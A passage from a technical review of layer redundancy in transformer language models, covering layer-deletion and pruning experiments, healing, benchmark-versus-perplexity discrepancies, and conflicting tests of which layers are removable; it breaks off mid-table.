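where k runs from l to N − 1 and J(k) is the derivative of the update of layer k. The sum has one term for each layer from l onwards, so early layers get a gradient with many terms and late layers get one with few. Ahmad and colleagues call this gradient fan-in asymmetry. They suggest that late layers learn less because their gradients are less varied, not because they are smaller. An optimiser can rescale a small gradient, but it cannot supply information that the gradient lacks.

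In a 16-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens, deleting a layer tended to do more damage if its gradients had been larger during training. The rank correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.83 in ResNet-50, an image network.

Two interventions then tested the explanation:

- Rescaling the gradients so that every layer's had the same size did not make the late layers more important. It made them less so.
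- Repeating each of the last four layers of an 8-layer model two to five times in a row, with the same weights, gave their gradients more terms. The number rose from 5, 4, 3 and 2 to 27, 33, 24 and 20. These layers then became more important than the first four.

The rescaling experiment is reasonable evidence that small gradients are not the cause. The repetition experiment is harder to interpret because a layer that runs five times is also applied five times in the forward pass, so deleting it should do more damage regardless of its gradient. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they count the terms without measuring how varied they are, and that their evidence only covers models up to 1.2 billion parameters.

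They also use the idea to design models whose attention sublayers get narrower with depth. One such model had the same perplexity (17.84) as a uniform 15-layer model trained with about the same compute, and its latency was 8.6% lower. Narrowing the late layers was therefore no worse for perplexity than removing a layer, but it was no better either, as it might have been if late layers needed less capacity than early ones. A model whose attention sublayers get wider with depth would test this more directly.

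The paper's results also show that a model can depend heavily on layers that add little to its quality. Ahmad and colleagues deleted the layers with the smallest gradients during training from the 16-layer model, without training it further. Deleting one layer raised perplexity from 17.9 to 19.8, and deleting four raised it to 59.8. A uniform 12-layer model trained from scratch reached 18.8. (The two sets of results are not perfectly comparable, since the intact 16-layer model scores 17.7 in the second.) Training with 16 layers instead of 12 therefore lowered perplexity by only about 6%, but once training had spread the work over 16 layers, deleting four of them more than tripled it. Similarly, in the tunnel experiments on image networks, shorter networks trained from scratch did nearly as well as longer ones.

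### Architecture or training?

Much of the similarity between states exists before training. Gahtan and colleagues compared nine trained models with randomly initialised networks of the same architecture. Effective depth, as a fraction of the number of layers, never differed by more than 0.018 between a trained model and its untrained counterpart. The researchers conclude that architecture and initialisation largely determine the order of magnitude of effective depth.

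Dividing by the number of layers makes the effect of training look smaller than it is. Multiplying the fractions by the number of layers gives an effective depth of 1.11 for untrained Llama-3.1-8B and 1.50 for the trained model. For Qwen3.5-4B, effective depth falls with training, from 1.50 to 1.12. These are large shifts on a scale that runs from 1 for identical states to 1.94 for uncorrelated updates. Effective depth barely changes for OLMo-2-7B. Training can therefore make the states more alike or less alike, depending on the model.

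Training can also keep changing these maps for a long time. In Pythia-1.4B, the gap to the reference fell from 44% after 2 billion tokens to 26% after 300 billion, but in the OLMo-2 models it stayed near 40% through trillions of tokens. Training also produced Gemma's unusual map. In Gemma-3-4B, the smallest of the three Gemma models measured, the gap was 44% with random weights and 2% in the released model.

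Gahtan and colleagues also tried to make states less alike by weakening the residual stream. They trained a small 12-layer model on Shakespeare's text, letter by letter, and multiplied the state by a factor γ before each sublayer added its output.

| γ | Effective depth | CKA of neighbouring layers | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 3.46 (lowest during training: 1.56) |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.76 |
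| 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.84 | 3.35 |
| 0.25 | 3.22 | 0.52 | 3.35 |

With γ at 0.5 or 0.25, the model learned only how common each letter is, so its map is weak evidence of how a working model would behave. The result for 0.75 is more informative. At that value, the two sublayers in each layer together shrink the old state to 56% of its length. If the layers' updates were equal in size and uncorrelated, neighbouring layers would have a CKA of only about 0.3. The measured value was 0.95, so the updates must have arranged the text in very similar ways. At least in this small model, accumulation was not the main reason for the bright map.

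Training has a clearer role in whether late layers are dispensable than in whether their states are alike. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained pre-normalised models of different depths and found that layers in the deeper models were, on average, less useful and more redundant. Some redundancy is therefore likely when depth increases under standard training. But the models that Kapl and colleagues grew depend more on their last layers than the standard model does, although both have the same pre-normalised architecture and number of layers. So pre-normalisation doesn't necessarily make late layers dispensable, even if it makes their states similar.

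## Removable layers: what deletion experiments found

A similarity map can suggest which layers a model might not need, but testing this requires deleting them. In the best-known experiments, researchers could delete between a fifth and a half of language models' layers before MMLU scores collapsed. The models got worse at predicting ordinary text and solving word problems after far fewer deletions, so whether a layer is removable may depend on the test.

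Deleting whole layers from smaller transformers goes back at least to *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019), which found that removing every other layer was hard to improve on and that removing several in a row was harmful. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) tried several rules for choosing which layers to delete from BERT-type models, including one that deletes layers whose input and output have a high cosine similarity.

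### Two procedures for choosing layers

Gromov and colleagues delete one run of consecutive layers:

1. Choose the number of layers to delete, n.
2. Run sample texts through the model. For every possible starting layer l, compute the angular distance between the state entering layer l and the state entering layer l + n, and average it over the texts.
3. Find the starting layer with the smallest average distance, l*.
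4. Delete layers l* to l* + n − 1, and feed the state that used to enter layer l* directly into layer l* + n.
5. Optionally, heal the model with a short fine-tuning run.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer separately:

1. Run unlabelled text through the model. They used PG19, a collection of books.
2. Compute the Block Influence of every layer i, averaging over all tokens t:

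   BI(i) = 1 − average of cos(x(i, t), x(i+1, t))

3. Sort the layers by this score and delete those with the lowest.

The deleted layers need not be neighbours, and the procedure doesn't check how much they change the state together. Suppose eight consecutive layers each turn the state by 10 degrees in the same direction. Each has a Block Influence of only 0.015, but together they turn the state by 80 degrees. The run-based procedure would measure an angular distance of 0.44 for these eight layers and would delete a different run of eight if one had a smaller distance.

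### Why a small change makes deletion plausible

If a run of layers hardly changes the state, deleting those layers leaves the next layer with nearly the same input. That layer's update should then be nearly the same too, and so should the updates of later layers.

A small angular distance can correspond to a considerable change. At a distance of 0.1, the two states are 18 degrees apart, so the output state has a component perpendicular to the input state that is 31% of the output state's length. Deleting the run removes that component.

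The error can also grow on its way to the output. Let δ(l) be the difference between the original and the shortened model's states at layer l. For small errors,

δ(l+1) ≈ δ(l) + J(l) δ(l)

where J(l) is the derivative of layer l's update with respect to its input. The residual stream carries the old error forward, and each layer adds the change in its own update. If every layer made the error 5% longer, it would grow by a factor of 1.6 over 10 layers and 7 over 40. Gromov and colleagues therefore expected deletions near the input to do more damage than deletions near the output.

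### Deleting a run of layers

Gromov and colleagues tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. In each, MMLU accuracy stayed roughly flat as they deleted more layers, then fell sharply to chance.

| Models | Layers | Share deleted when MMLU falls to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B | 32, 40 and 80 | about 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | about 35% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 32 | about 25% |
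| Qwen 7B and 14B (first generation) | 32 and 40 | about 20% |

These results were measured after healing, but healing only kept MMLU accuracy slightly closer to the original and moved the collapse to a slightly larger fraction of layers removed. The paper's main text describes giving the model five example questions before each test question, whereas its appendix describes giving none. This discrepancy matters little, because changing the number of examples hardly affected the results for Llama-2-13B.

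Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a short text, also stayed flat and then fell suddenly, although healing helped more there. The larger Llama-2 models seemed to tolerate deletion better. Gromov and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have had more training relative to their size, leaving fewer spare parameters, or that a deeper model can lose more layers before its performance drops.

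Deleting any number of layers, however, lowered Llama-2-70B's accuracy on two other tests, GSM8K and HellaSwag. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

### What healing repairs

For healing, Gromov and colleagues trained the shortened models on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text from C4. They used QLoRA, which stores the original weights at 4-bit precision and leaves them fixed. Training changes only a small correction to some of the weight matrices:

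W′ = W + AB

A and B are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, was between 2 and 64 depending on the model. The corrections applied only to the MLPs. Each experiment fit on a single 40 GB GPU. Llama-2's original training used about 2 trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times as many as the longer healing runs.

Healing had a much larger effect on the loss than on MMLU accuracy. Without healing, the loss on held-out C4 text rose to the level of uniform guessing at about the same fraction of deleted layers at which MMLU accuracy collapsed. After healing, the loss was close to that of the intact model and rose slowly and steadily as more layers were deleted. In Llama-2-70B, this steady rise continued until at least 80% of the layers were deleted, even though MMLU accuracy had fallen to chance with less than 55% deleted.

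A simpler rule, which skips the similarity measurements, deletes the n layers just before the last one. Without healing, Llama-2-70B's accuracy on MMLU and BoolQ fell quickly, and its loss rose rapidly after even small deletions. With healing, the rule did nearly as well as choosing the run of layers by angular distance.

Gromov and colleagues conclude that healing repairs the mismatch at the gap and doesn't add new knowledge to the model. This is plausible because healing involves little training, but it could also train the remaining layers to perform some of the deleted layers' computation. A good score after healing therefore shows that the remaining layers can do the task after some retraining, which is a weaker result than a good score straight after deletion.

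### The distance charts and the last layer

Gromov and colleagues plot the angular distances for each model with the starting layer on the horizontal axis and the length of the run on the vertical axis. Every cell in a row compares states the same number of layers apart, so a row contains the same comparisons as one diagonal of an ordinary similarity map. For each run length, the procedure deletes the run with the smallest distance in that row. Each row has its own colour scale, so colours can be compared only within a row.

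In most models, the smallest distances were among the later layers. A network whose layers all contributed equally would show the same pattern. The first-generation Qwen models also had isolated patches of high similarity among their early layers. Gromov and colleagues think these patches may explain why those models tolerated fewer deletions.

The procedure almost never deletes the last layer, because that layer usually changes the state a lot. The last few layers all seemed important in Phi-2 and, for the longest runs, in Llama-2-7B.

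Men and colleagues deleted the last layer of Llama-2-7B, then each of its parts separately, and measured perplexity on 100 samples from PG19. Perplexity rose from 7.60 in the intact model to 13.37 without the last layer, 12.35 without only its MLP, and 7.65 without only its attention sublayer. They suggest that the last MLP is part of the output stage and helps turn the hidden state into scores for the vocabulary. This would explain why it matters even though the layers just before it often don't.

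### Deleting the layers with the lowest Block Influence

Men and colleagues deleted about a quarter of the parameters from each of four models and, without retraining the models, tested them on thirteen benchmarks in English and Chinese. In the table, XSum measures how well a model summarises news articles.

| Model | Parameters deleted | Average of 13 tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
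| Llama-2-7B | 27.1% | 47.8 → 41.2 | 45.4 → 44.0 | 71.3 → 53.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.6% | 55.1 → 50.5 | 55.0 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 66.6 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 24.2% | 57.7 → 49.1 | 53.9 → 45.8 | 67.6 → 57.0 | 20.8 → 0.0 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 24.7% | 62.3 → 54.4 | 59.5 → 52.1 | 71.1 → 60.6 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

(The paper's introduction gives 52.2 instead of 54.7 for Llama-2-13B's MMLU score after deletion.)

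Men and colleagues summarise these results as keeping about 90% of performance while removing about 25% of the parameters. The averages understate the damage because they include tests on which the intact model was already at chance level. Intact Llama-2-7B scores 33.0 on a test with three options and 50.0 on one with two, so removing layers could hardly lower those scores. The same model lost nearly all its ability to summarise after the removal. The two 13-billion-parameter models kept most of theirs, so size seems to help here as well.

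Replacing the deleted layers of Llama-2-7B with small MLPs and retraining raised the average score from 41.2 to 43.2, but the XSum score recovered only to 4.9.

Men and colleagues also tested two language models without standard attention, deleting a quarter of each. Mamba-2.8B kept 90% of its average score and RWKV-7B kept 73%, so tolerance of deletion isn't specific to transformers. Both models were close to chance on several of the tests before any deletion, so these percentages too overstate how much ability the models kept.

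### Attention and MLP sublayers

A layer can contain both a necessary part and a redundant one. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, tested this by deleting attention sublayers, MLP sublayers and whole layers separately. They used 256 passages from C4 to measure the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after each part, then deleted the parts that changed the stream least. The table gives average accuracy on eight question-answering tests, without healing.

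| Model | Layers | Intact | 8 whole layers deleted | 8 MLPs deleted | 8 attention sublayers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 70.3% | 58.6% | 53.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 68.2% | 60.7% | 61.9% | 68.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 73.9% | 67.7% | 72.5% | 73.7% |

The attention sublayers were much easier to remove. With 40 of its 80 attention sublayers removed, Llama-2-70B still averaged 71.5% and generated text 1.48 times as fast. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) reports a similar result for Llama-2-13B. Removing a third of its attention sublayers lowered average performance by 1.8% according to the first version of the paper and by 0.9% according to the published version.

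The effect of deleting attention sublayers varies by model. Removing half of them lowered Llama-2-13B's MMLU score from 55.1% to 51.5% and the newer Llama-3-8B's from 65.5% to 38.2%.

He and colleagues also ran a harder test, with inputs of 2,000 to 14,000 tokens. They gave a long-context version of Llama-2-7B examples of bank customers' requests and asked it to sort new ones into 77 categories. Deleting two attention sublayers made almost no difference, but deleting eight lowered average accuracy from 65.6% to 48.0%. Deleting eight MLPs lowered it to 39.0%.

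The same deletion can affect scores very differently even on two multiple-choice tests. When He and colleagues removed 16 MLPs from Llama-2-70B, its MMLU score rose slightly from 68.5% to 69.1%, but its BoolQ score fell from 83.8% to 53.6%.

Their results for whole layers are considerably worse than those of Gromov and colleagues. Deleting 16 layers of Llama-2-70B lowered its MMLU score to 29.3%, whereas Gromov and colleagues could delete about twice as many before the score collapsed. Healing probably explains little of this difference, since it had only a modest effect on MMLU. More likely, scoring layers one at a time led to different layers being deleted than choosing a single run of consecutive layers did.

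In a later version of the study, He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, give three reasons why attention changes the residual stream so little:

- **Sparse attention patterns.** Many heads focus on very few tokens. If one of these is an attention sink, the head adds almost nothing.
- **Over-smoothed token states.** When the states of different tokens are already alike, a weighted average of them gives each token little new information.
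- **Small outputs.** The attention outputs are short compared with the residual stream.

The paper also reports that deleting MLPs severely impairs a model's ability to distinguish between tokens, which fits the larger losses. The finding is plausible because MLPs, unlike attention, process each token separately.

He and colleagues found the same redundancy in attention sublayers throughout training and even in randomly initialised models. An untrained model cannot answer questions, so redundancy there can only mean that attention makes small updates. Averaging is enough to make them small. The average of 100 unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.1, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over many tokens has a small output even before training. The result helps explain why attention updates are small, but it doesn't show that a trained model can do without them.

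### Why MMLU can stay flat while the loss rises

Men and colleagues' results for a version of Llama-2-7B with compressed weights show how far the two measures can diverge.

| Layers left | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.03 | 43.17% |
| 31 | 8.37 | 42.88% |
| 29 | 9.44 | 42.31% |
| 27 | 11.42 | 43.17% |
| 24 | 22.29 | 41.68% |
| 23 | 40.78 | 43.35% |

Perplexity rose fivefold, as the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell from about 1 in 8 to 1 in 41. The MMLU score still ended slightly higher.

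An MMLU question requires only one decision, and the test compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D. Suppose the intact model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05. After layer deletion, the model gives the correct letter 0.10 and each of the others 0.08, and the remaining 0.66 goes to tokens that make no sense as an answer. The loss on this token rises from 0.16 to 2.30, but the answer still counts as correct because the correct letter is the most probable of the four.

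This also helps explain why accuracy can drop suddenly. A question is still answered correctly until another letter scores higher than the correct one, and further deletions may then change many answers at once. It's harder to explain why the healed loss doesn't jump at the same point, and Gromov and colleagues leave this open. All MMLU questions may depend on a common step, such as turning a chosen answer into the right letter. Losing that step would ruin the MMLU score but barely affect the loss on web text.

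HellaSwag is also multiple-choice, but He and colleagues score it by comparing the length-adjusted probabilities the model assigns to whole endings. Each ending contains many ordinary words, so the score depends on the same token probabilities as the loss. This could partly explain why HellaSwag accuracy falls as soon as the loss starts to rise.

### Text generation

When a model generates an answer, it selects each token from the whole vocabulary, and each selected token becomes part of the input for the next. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of task on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

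| Test | Intact | 8 attention sublayers deleted | 8 MLPs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 5 multiple-choice tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| Average of 5 generation tests | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

Without eight of its MLPs, the model kept most of its score on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, but solved no GSM8K problems. Its score also collapsed on NQ-Open, which consists of factual questions with short answers. The format of a test therefore affects how much the score drops, even when the test mainly measures factual knowledge.

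Deleting attention sublayers did less damage than deleting MLPs, but it also removed fewer parameters, about 0.3 billion compared with 1.4 billion. On document retrieval, deleting attention did more damage. Removing eight attention sublayers from a version of Mistral trained for retrieval lowered its score from 58.9 to 53.4, while removing eight MLPs lowered it to 56.8.

To explain the failures in generation, He and colleagues altered one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the states, the scores for every token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities with the originals. Except at the first and last layers, the states and scores stayed very similar. The probabilities changed much more. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so raising one token's score by 2 multiplies its odds against any other token by 7.4.

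For example, if two tokens have scores of 20 and 18, the first has a probability of 88%. If the scores change to 19 and 19.5, that probability drops to 38%, although the cosine similarity between the two pairs of scores is 0.998.

The softmax can't be the whole explanation, though. It preserves the order of the scores, so a model that always picks the most probable token would generate the same text without it. In the example, the order had already changed before the softmax, because high cosine similarity between two sets of scores doesn't guarantee that the same token ranks first in both.

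Once a shortened model picks a different token, it continues from a different text. Men and colleagues likewise suggest that accumulated errors explain the poor results in generation. An experiment by Gromov and colleagues shows that a long output alone isn't enough to cause a collapse. They had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy again stayed roughly flat as they deleted layers. The intact model scored only about 43% in this format, compared with 69% when it answered directly, so there was less accuracy to lose. Many MMLU questions may also not require written steps, in which case mistakes in the steps would do little harm.

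Generation tests can exaggerate the damage from deletion when they require answers in a specific format. In one example from *What Matters in Transformers?*, a mathematics model with ten attention sublayers removed still reached the right answer to a GSM8K problem but didn't mark it in the required format. With twelve removed, it got the arithmetic wrong.

### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Their scores usually improve with a larger token budget, an effect called test-time scaling. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this effect persists in two such models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, after their layers are reduced. They removed layers selected by Block Influence, removed the deepest layers, or merged neighbouring ones. They then tested the models on competition mathematics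 (MATH500 and AIME24) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), with budgets from 512 to 8,192 tokens. A language model judged the answers, so formatting errors are unlikely to explain the results.

Qwen3-8B still improved with a larger token budget after one layer was deleted, but with two or three deleted, its accuracy dropped sharply and extra tokens hardly helped. Deleting a single layer from s1.1-7B did substantial damage, and with two deleted, longer reasoning sometimes made the results worse.

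The paper is somewhat inconsistent about Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME24. According to its introduction, accuracy collapses after one layer is deleted, but in the more detailed tests the model kept most of its accuracy after one deletion. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 percentage points. In both accounts, the model fails on AIME24 after a few deletions, while its MMLU score declines only gradually.

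Long answers are especially vulnerable to layer deletion because every token is another chance for a fatal error. If deletion caused such an error at one token in a thousand, a 100-token solution would still succeed 90% of the time, but an 8,000-token solution would succeed only 0.03% of the time. Real reasoning models can sometimes correct their mistakes, but Wang and colleagues found that the shortened models did this less well and often got stuck in loops. On one AIME24 problem, s1.1-7B with one layer deleted found the correct prime number, 17, then kept repeating the same statement about divisibility.

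Wang and colleagues let Qwen3-8B try each AIME24 problem up to 32 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. More attempts still helped after layers were deleted, but with two or more layers gone, the model still solved far fewer problems than the original.

The best fine-tuning results came from training all the weights on 10,000 worked mathematics solutions. This considerably improved the models with two or three layers deleted, but they still fell far short of the intact model, and the gap widened as the token budget grew. Wang and colleagues note that retraining on a much larger scale might restore the lost ability.

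These results greatly narrow the claim that models can do without a quarter of their layers with little loss in performance. Three layers are only 8% of Qwen3-8B's 36. Newer models may have fewer removable layers than Llama-2, but these tests were also much harder, so the comparison is weak evidence for a trend.

*Don't Drop Dropout* reports that randomly skipping layers during training makes models more robust to losing layers later, but that large language models are now rarely trained this way. The deletion experiments used dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights of each layer. Their results may not apply to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A layer in such a model could have a low average Block Influence and still make large updates for the few tokens that reach a particular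 expert.

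## Similar, removable, replaceable, reorderable: tests of redundancy that disagree

Researchers test whether a model needs particular layers by deleting them, overwriting one with a copy of another, swapping two, running neighbouring layers in parallel, or running the same layers twice. They tend to call a layer redundant if it passes whichever test they use, but the tests measure different things and often give conflicting results. In one comparison on Qwen3-8B, deleting the layer that looked most replaceable did over four times as much damage as deleting the one that looked easiest to reorder.

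### Six operations on a pair of layers

Take two neighbouring layers that compute the updates f and g, and let x be the state entering the first. The intact pair turns x into

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

In the table, a pass on the first test means a high similarity score, and a pass on any other test means that the model's output or test score hardly changes.

| Test | State after the pair | What a pass shows |
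|---|---|---|
| Compare a layer's input and output | As above | The layer changes the state little, by the chosen score |
| Delete the second layer | x + f(x) | The model can manage this test without g |
| Overwrite the second layer with the first | x + f(x) + f(x + f(x)) | f can stand in for g at g's position |
| Exchange the two layers | x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)) | Their order hardly matters |
| Run them in parallel | x + f(x) + g(x) | g does not need f's update as input |
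| Repeat the pair | The pair's output, passed through the pair again | The layers can work on their own output |

Overwriting a layer with its neighbour is the same as deleting the layer and running the neighbour twice. If the layer's own update g is negligible and the neighbour's update f is large, deleting the layer is harmless, but overwriting it may not be, because f is then applied twice.

Swapping the two layers or running them in parallel keeps both f and g. Running them in parallel changes the result by g(x + f(x)) − g(x), which is how much f's update changes g's output. Swapping them changes the result by the difference between that quantity and f(x + g(x)) − f(x), which is how much g's update changes f's output. If both quantities are small, the pair passes both tests.

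Passing these tests doesn't show that the model could do without either layer. Suppose f looks up which country a city is in, while g works out the tense of a sentence, and the two write to separate parts of the state. Neither uses what the other writes, so their order makes almost no difference (normalisation would let them affect each other slightly). But deleting either removes information that the other does not supply.

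### A small update that decides the answer

Suppose a token's state is (10, 0) and the model has to answer a yes-or-no question. One layer uses attention to find the answer elsewhere in the text and changes the state to (10, 0.5) for yes or (10, −0.5) for no. A later readout multiplies the second coordinate by 20, giving 10 or −10, and the sign determines the answer.

The cosine similarity between this layer's input and output is 10/√100.25, or 0.999. Its Block Influence is therefore about 0.001, and a pruning method based on that score would probably remove the layer early. But without this layer the readout is 0 for every text, and the model does no better than chance. CKA can also fail to show that the layer matters. If the first coordinate were 5 for half the texts and 15 for the other half, regardless of the answer, the CKA between the layer's input and output would be 0.99995.

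In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any labelled dataset without duplicate inputs and any small number ε, they construct a transformer with at least three layers that answers every item correctly. One of its middle layers has a cosine score, the same quantity as Block Influence, of ε. This is the lowest score in the network, yet deleting that layer makes every answer wrong.

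Their simplest construction has three coordinates, and the correct class is the same for every input. The model chooses the first class if the first coordinate is larger than the second. The values in the table are illustrative.

| Step | State afterwards | Cosine score of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
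| Layer 3 adds 100 times the first coordinate to itself and removes the 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

Without layer 2, the first coordinate stays at 0 and the model chooses the wrong class. Layer 1 looks important only because it makes a large change, but that change does not affect the answer.

The theorem shows that such networks can exist, but not how often trained models behave like them. Hinostroza and colleagues tested this by deleting single layers from Mistral, Pythia and OLMo and measuring accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, which clearly matter, and compared the remaining 28 layers of each model. Deleting a layer with a higher cosine score tended to reduce accuracy more, but the correlation between the score and the change in accuracy was only −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The score therefore accounts for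 about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in these models, respectively.

They also report that the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Requiring the exact rank is a very strict standard, because removing one layer often does nearly the same damage as removing another, so their exact order means little. A random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong in 96.4% of cases. The failure rate was 53.6% when they counted only the errors they considered substantial.

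Layer 16 of OLMo comes close to the thought experiment. It has a very low cosine score, yet deleting it caused what the paper describes as an average accuracy drop of 66% over the ten datasets. This figure probably doesn't mean 66 percentage points. The paper's plots use a relevance score that measures the loss relative to chance:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy with it − chance)

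The score treats accuracy below chance as equal to chance. On a four-choice test where the intact model scored 45%, a relevance of 66% would mean a fall of about 13 points, to about 32%. That is still a very large loss from removing one layer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, OLMo fell to chance without that layer.

The damage also depended on the task. By the same relevance score, deleting layer 14 of OLMo lowered performance by about 41% on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems with solutions, but only by about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral improved its MathInstruct result by about 25% and worsened its CodeAlpaca result by about 6%. The cosine scores looked almost the same on every dataset, but they are computed without reference to the correct answers. Such stability is therefore poor evidence for the conclusion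 He and colleagues drew from it, that a layer's importance is largely independent of the task.

### Two layers that write the same feature

Suppose two layers, A and B, both detect French text, and each adds 1 to the same coordinate when the text is French. A later layer classifies the text as French if the coordinate is above 0.5. In the intact network, the coordinate is 2. Deleting either A or B leaves it at 1, so each layer is removable on its own. Deleting both leaves it at 0, and the network no longer classifies the text as French.

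If two layers do the same job, the network can lose either one but not both. Testing layers one at a time would therefore put both on the list for deletion, though neither is useless, because the network needs the job they do.

Similarity scores can be even more misleading if B is a pure backup that adds 1 only when the coordinate is still 0. In the intact network, B's input and output are then identical and deleting B changes nothing, but if A is deleted, the network depends on B completely.

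Real models also have layers whose importance depends on which others are present. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared several ways of choosing layers to delete. In GPT-2-Medium, an older model with 24 layers, a method that tests each layer separately on a small sample of text ranked layers 2 and 3 as the least important. Deleting layer 3 alone raised perplexity by 5.3%, but deleting both raised it by 63.2%. This fits the thought experiment, though it doesn't prove that the two layers write the same feature.

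A later layer can also become harmful when earlier ones are missing. When Garcia deleted layers 1 and 2 of Qwen3-8B, its perplexity rose from 12.1 to 63.2. Deleting layer 3 as well lowered it to 25.6. Layer 3 was presumably useful in the intact model, but it raised perplexity once its usual input was gone.

One way to deal with these interactions is to retest the remaining layers after every deletion. Hinostroza and colleagues did this for Mistral on MathInstruct. Deleting the eight layers with the lowest relevance in the intact model left an accuracy of 0.22. When they recomputed relevance after each deletion, they deleted a different set of eight, and accuracy was 0.44. Layer 17 went from moderately to highly relevant as other layers were deleted.

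### Choosing layers by perplexity or by task

Even when researchers delete a whole set of layers together, the result depends on what they try to preserve. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) chose 7 or 9 layers to delete from each of Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, in versions with about 8 billion parameters. One criterion was perplexity on C4, and the other was a task margin based on how strongly the model prefers the right answers to commonsense questions over the wrong ones.

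They combined each criterion with seven search methods. The simplest, one-shot selection, deletes each layer separately, scores the resulting model, and then removes the layers whose deletion did the least damage. The others include greedy deletion, which rescores the remaining layers after each removal, and a genetic algorithm, which searches over whole sets of layers.

The table shows the results of deleting seven layers chosen by one-shot selection, without healing. Perplexity is the mean over three datasets, and accuracy is the mean over six multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score about 38%.

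| Model | Criterion | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (intact) | 10.3 | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 21.0 | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Task margin | 166 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | None (intact) | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Perplexity | 25.4 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Task margin | 7,165 | 55.4% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, all seven searches gave a perplexity of about 20 under the perplexity criterion. Under the task margin, one-shot selection gave 166, and other searches went as high as 1,370. The model with a perplexity of 166 predicted ordinary text much worse than the one with a perplexity of 21, but it answered slightly more questions correctly. For Qwen3-8B, one-shot selection by task margin gave worse perplexity and worse accuracy, so choosing layers for a task does not reliably help even on similar tasks.

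Layers that appear redundant on one test can matter greatly on another. Removing seven layers from Qwen3-8B, chosen greedily by task margin, barely changed its BoolQ accuracy, which went from 86.6% to 86.4%. But HellaSwag accuracy fell from 74.9% to 52.9%, and mean perplexity rose from 15.6 to 994.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the criterion matters more than the search method. This holds for perplexity, which often changed by one to three orders of magnitude when they changed the criterion, but not for accuracy. As they acknowledge, changing the criterion shifted mean accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search method shifted it by up to 7.5. They also changed the text and the scoring rule together, so the results cannot separate the two effects, and they used a single random seed.

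The searches agreed only partly on which layers to delete. Under the perplexity criterion, the average overlap between two searches was 0.63 for the Llama models and 0.36 for Qwen3-8B. Overlap here is the number of shared layers divided by the number of distinct layers in the two sets combined, so two sets of seven that share five layers have an overlap of 0.56. Even with the model, the criterion and the number of deletions fixed, there was often no single set of redundant layers.

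### Overwriting and exchanging layers

Garcia compared replacement, which copies one layer over another, with interchange, which swaps the two. After each operation, he used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities had changed. KL divergence is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. For replacement, he copied each layer of a pair over the other in turn and kept the larger of the two average divergences.

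Swapping two layers and replacing one with the other gave very different results on Qwen3-8B. For layers 25 and 26, swapping produced a divergence of 0.056 and replacing produced 0.334. Replacing produced a divergence of at least 0.17 for every pair up to three layers apart. Both operations produced much lower divergences on Llama-3.1-8B, where replacing gave a value below 0.05 for 27 of the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers.

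He then used these scores to choose which layers to delete. The table shows the increase in perplexity on WikiText-2, measured on about 5,000 words. Where only one layer was deleted, its number is in brackets.

| Chosen by | Qwen3-8B, 1 layer | Qwen3-8B, 3 layers | Llama-3.1-8B, 1 layer | Llama-3.1-8B, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
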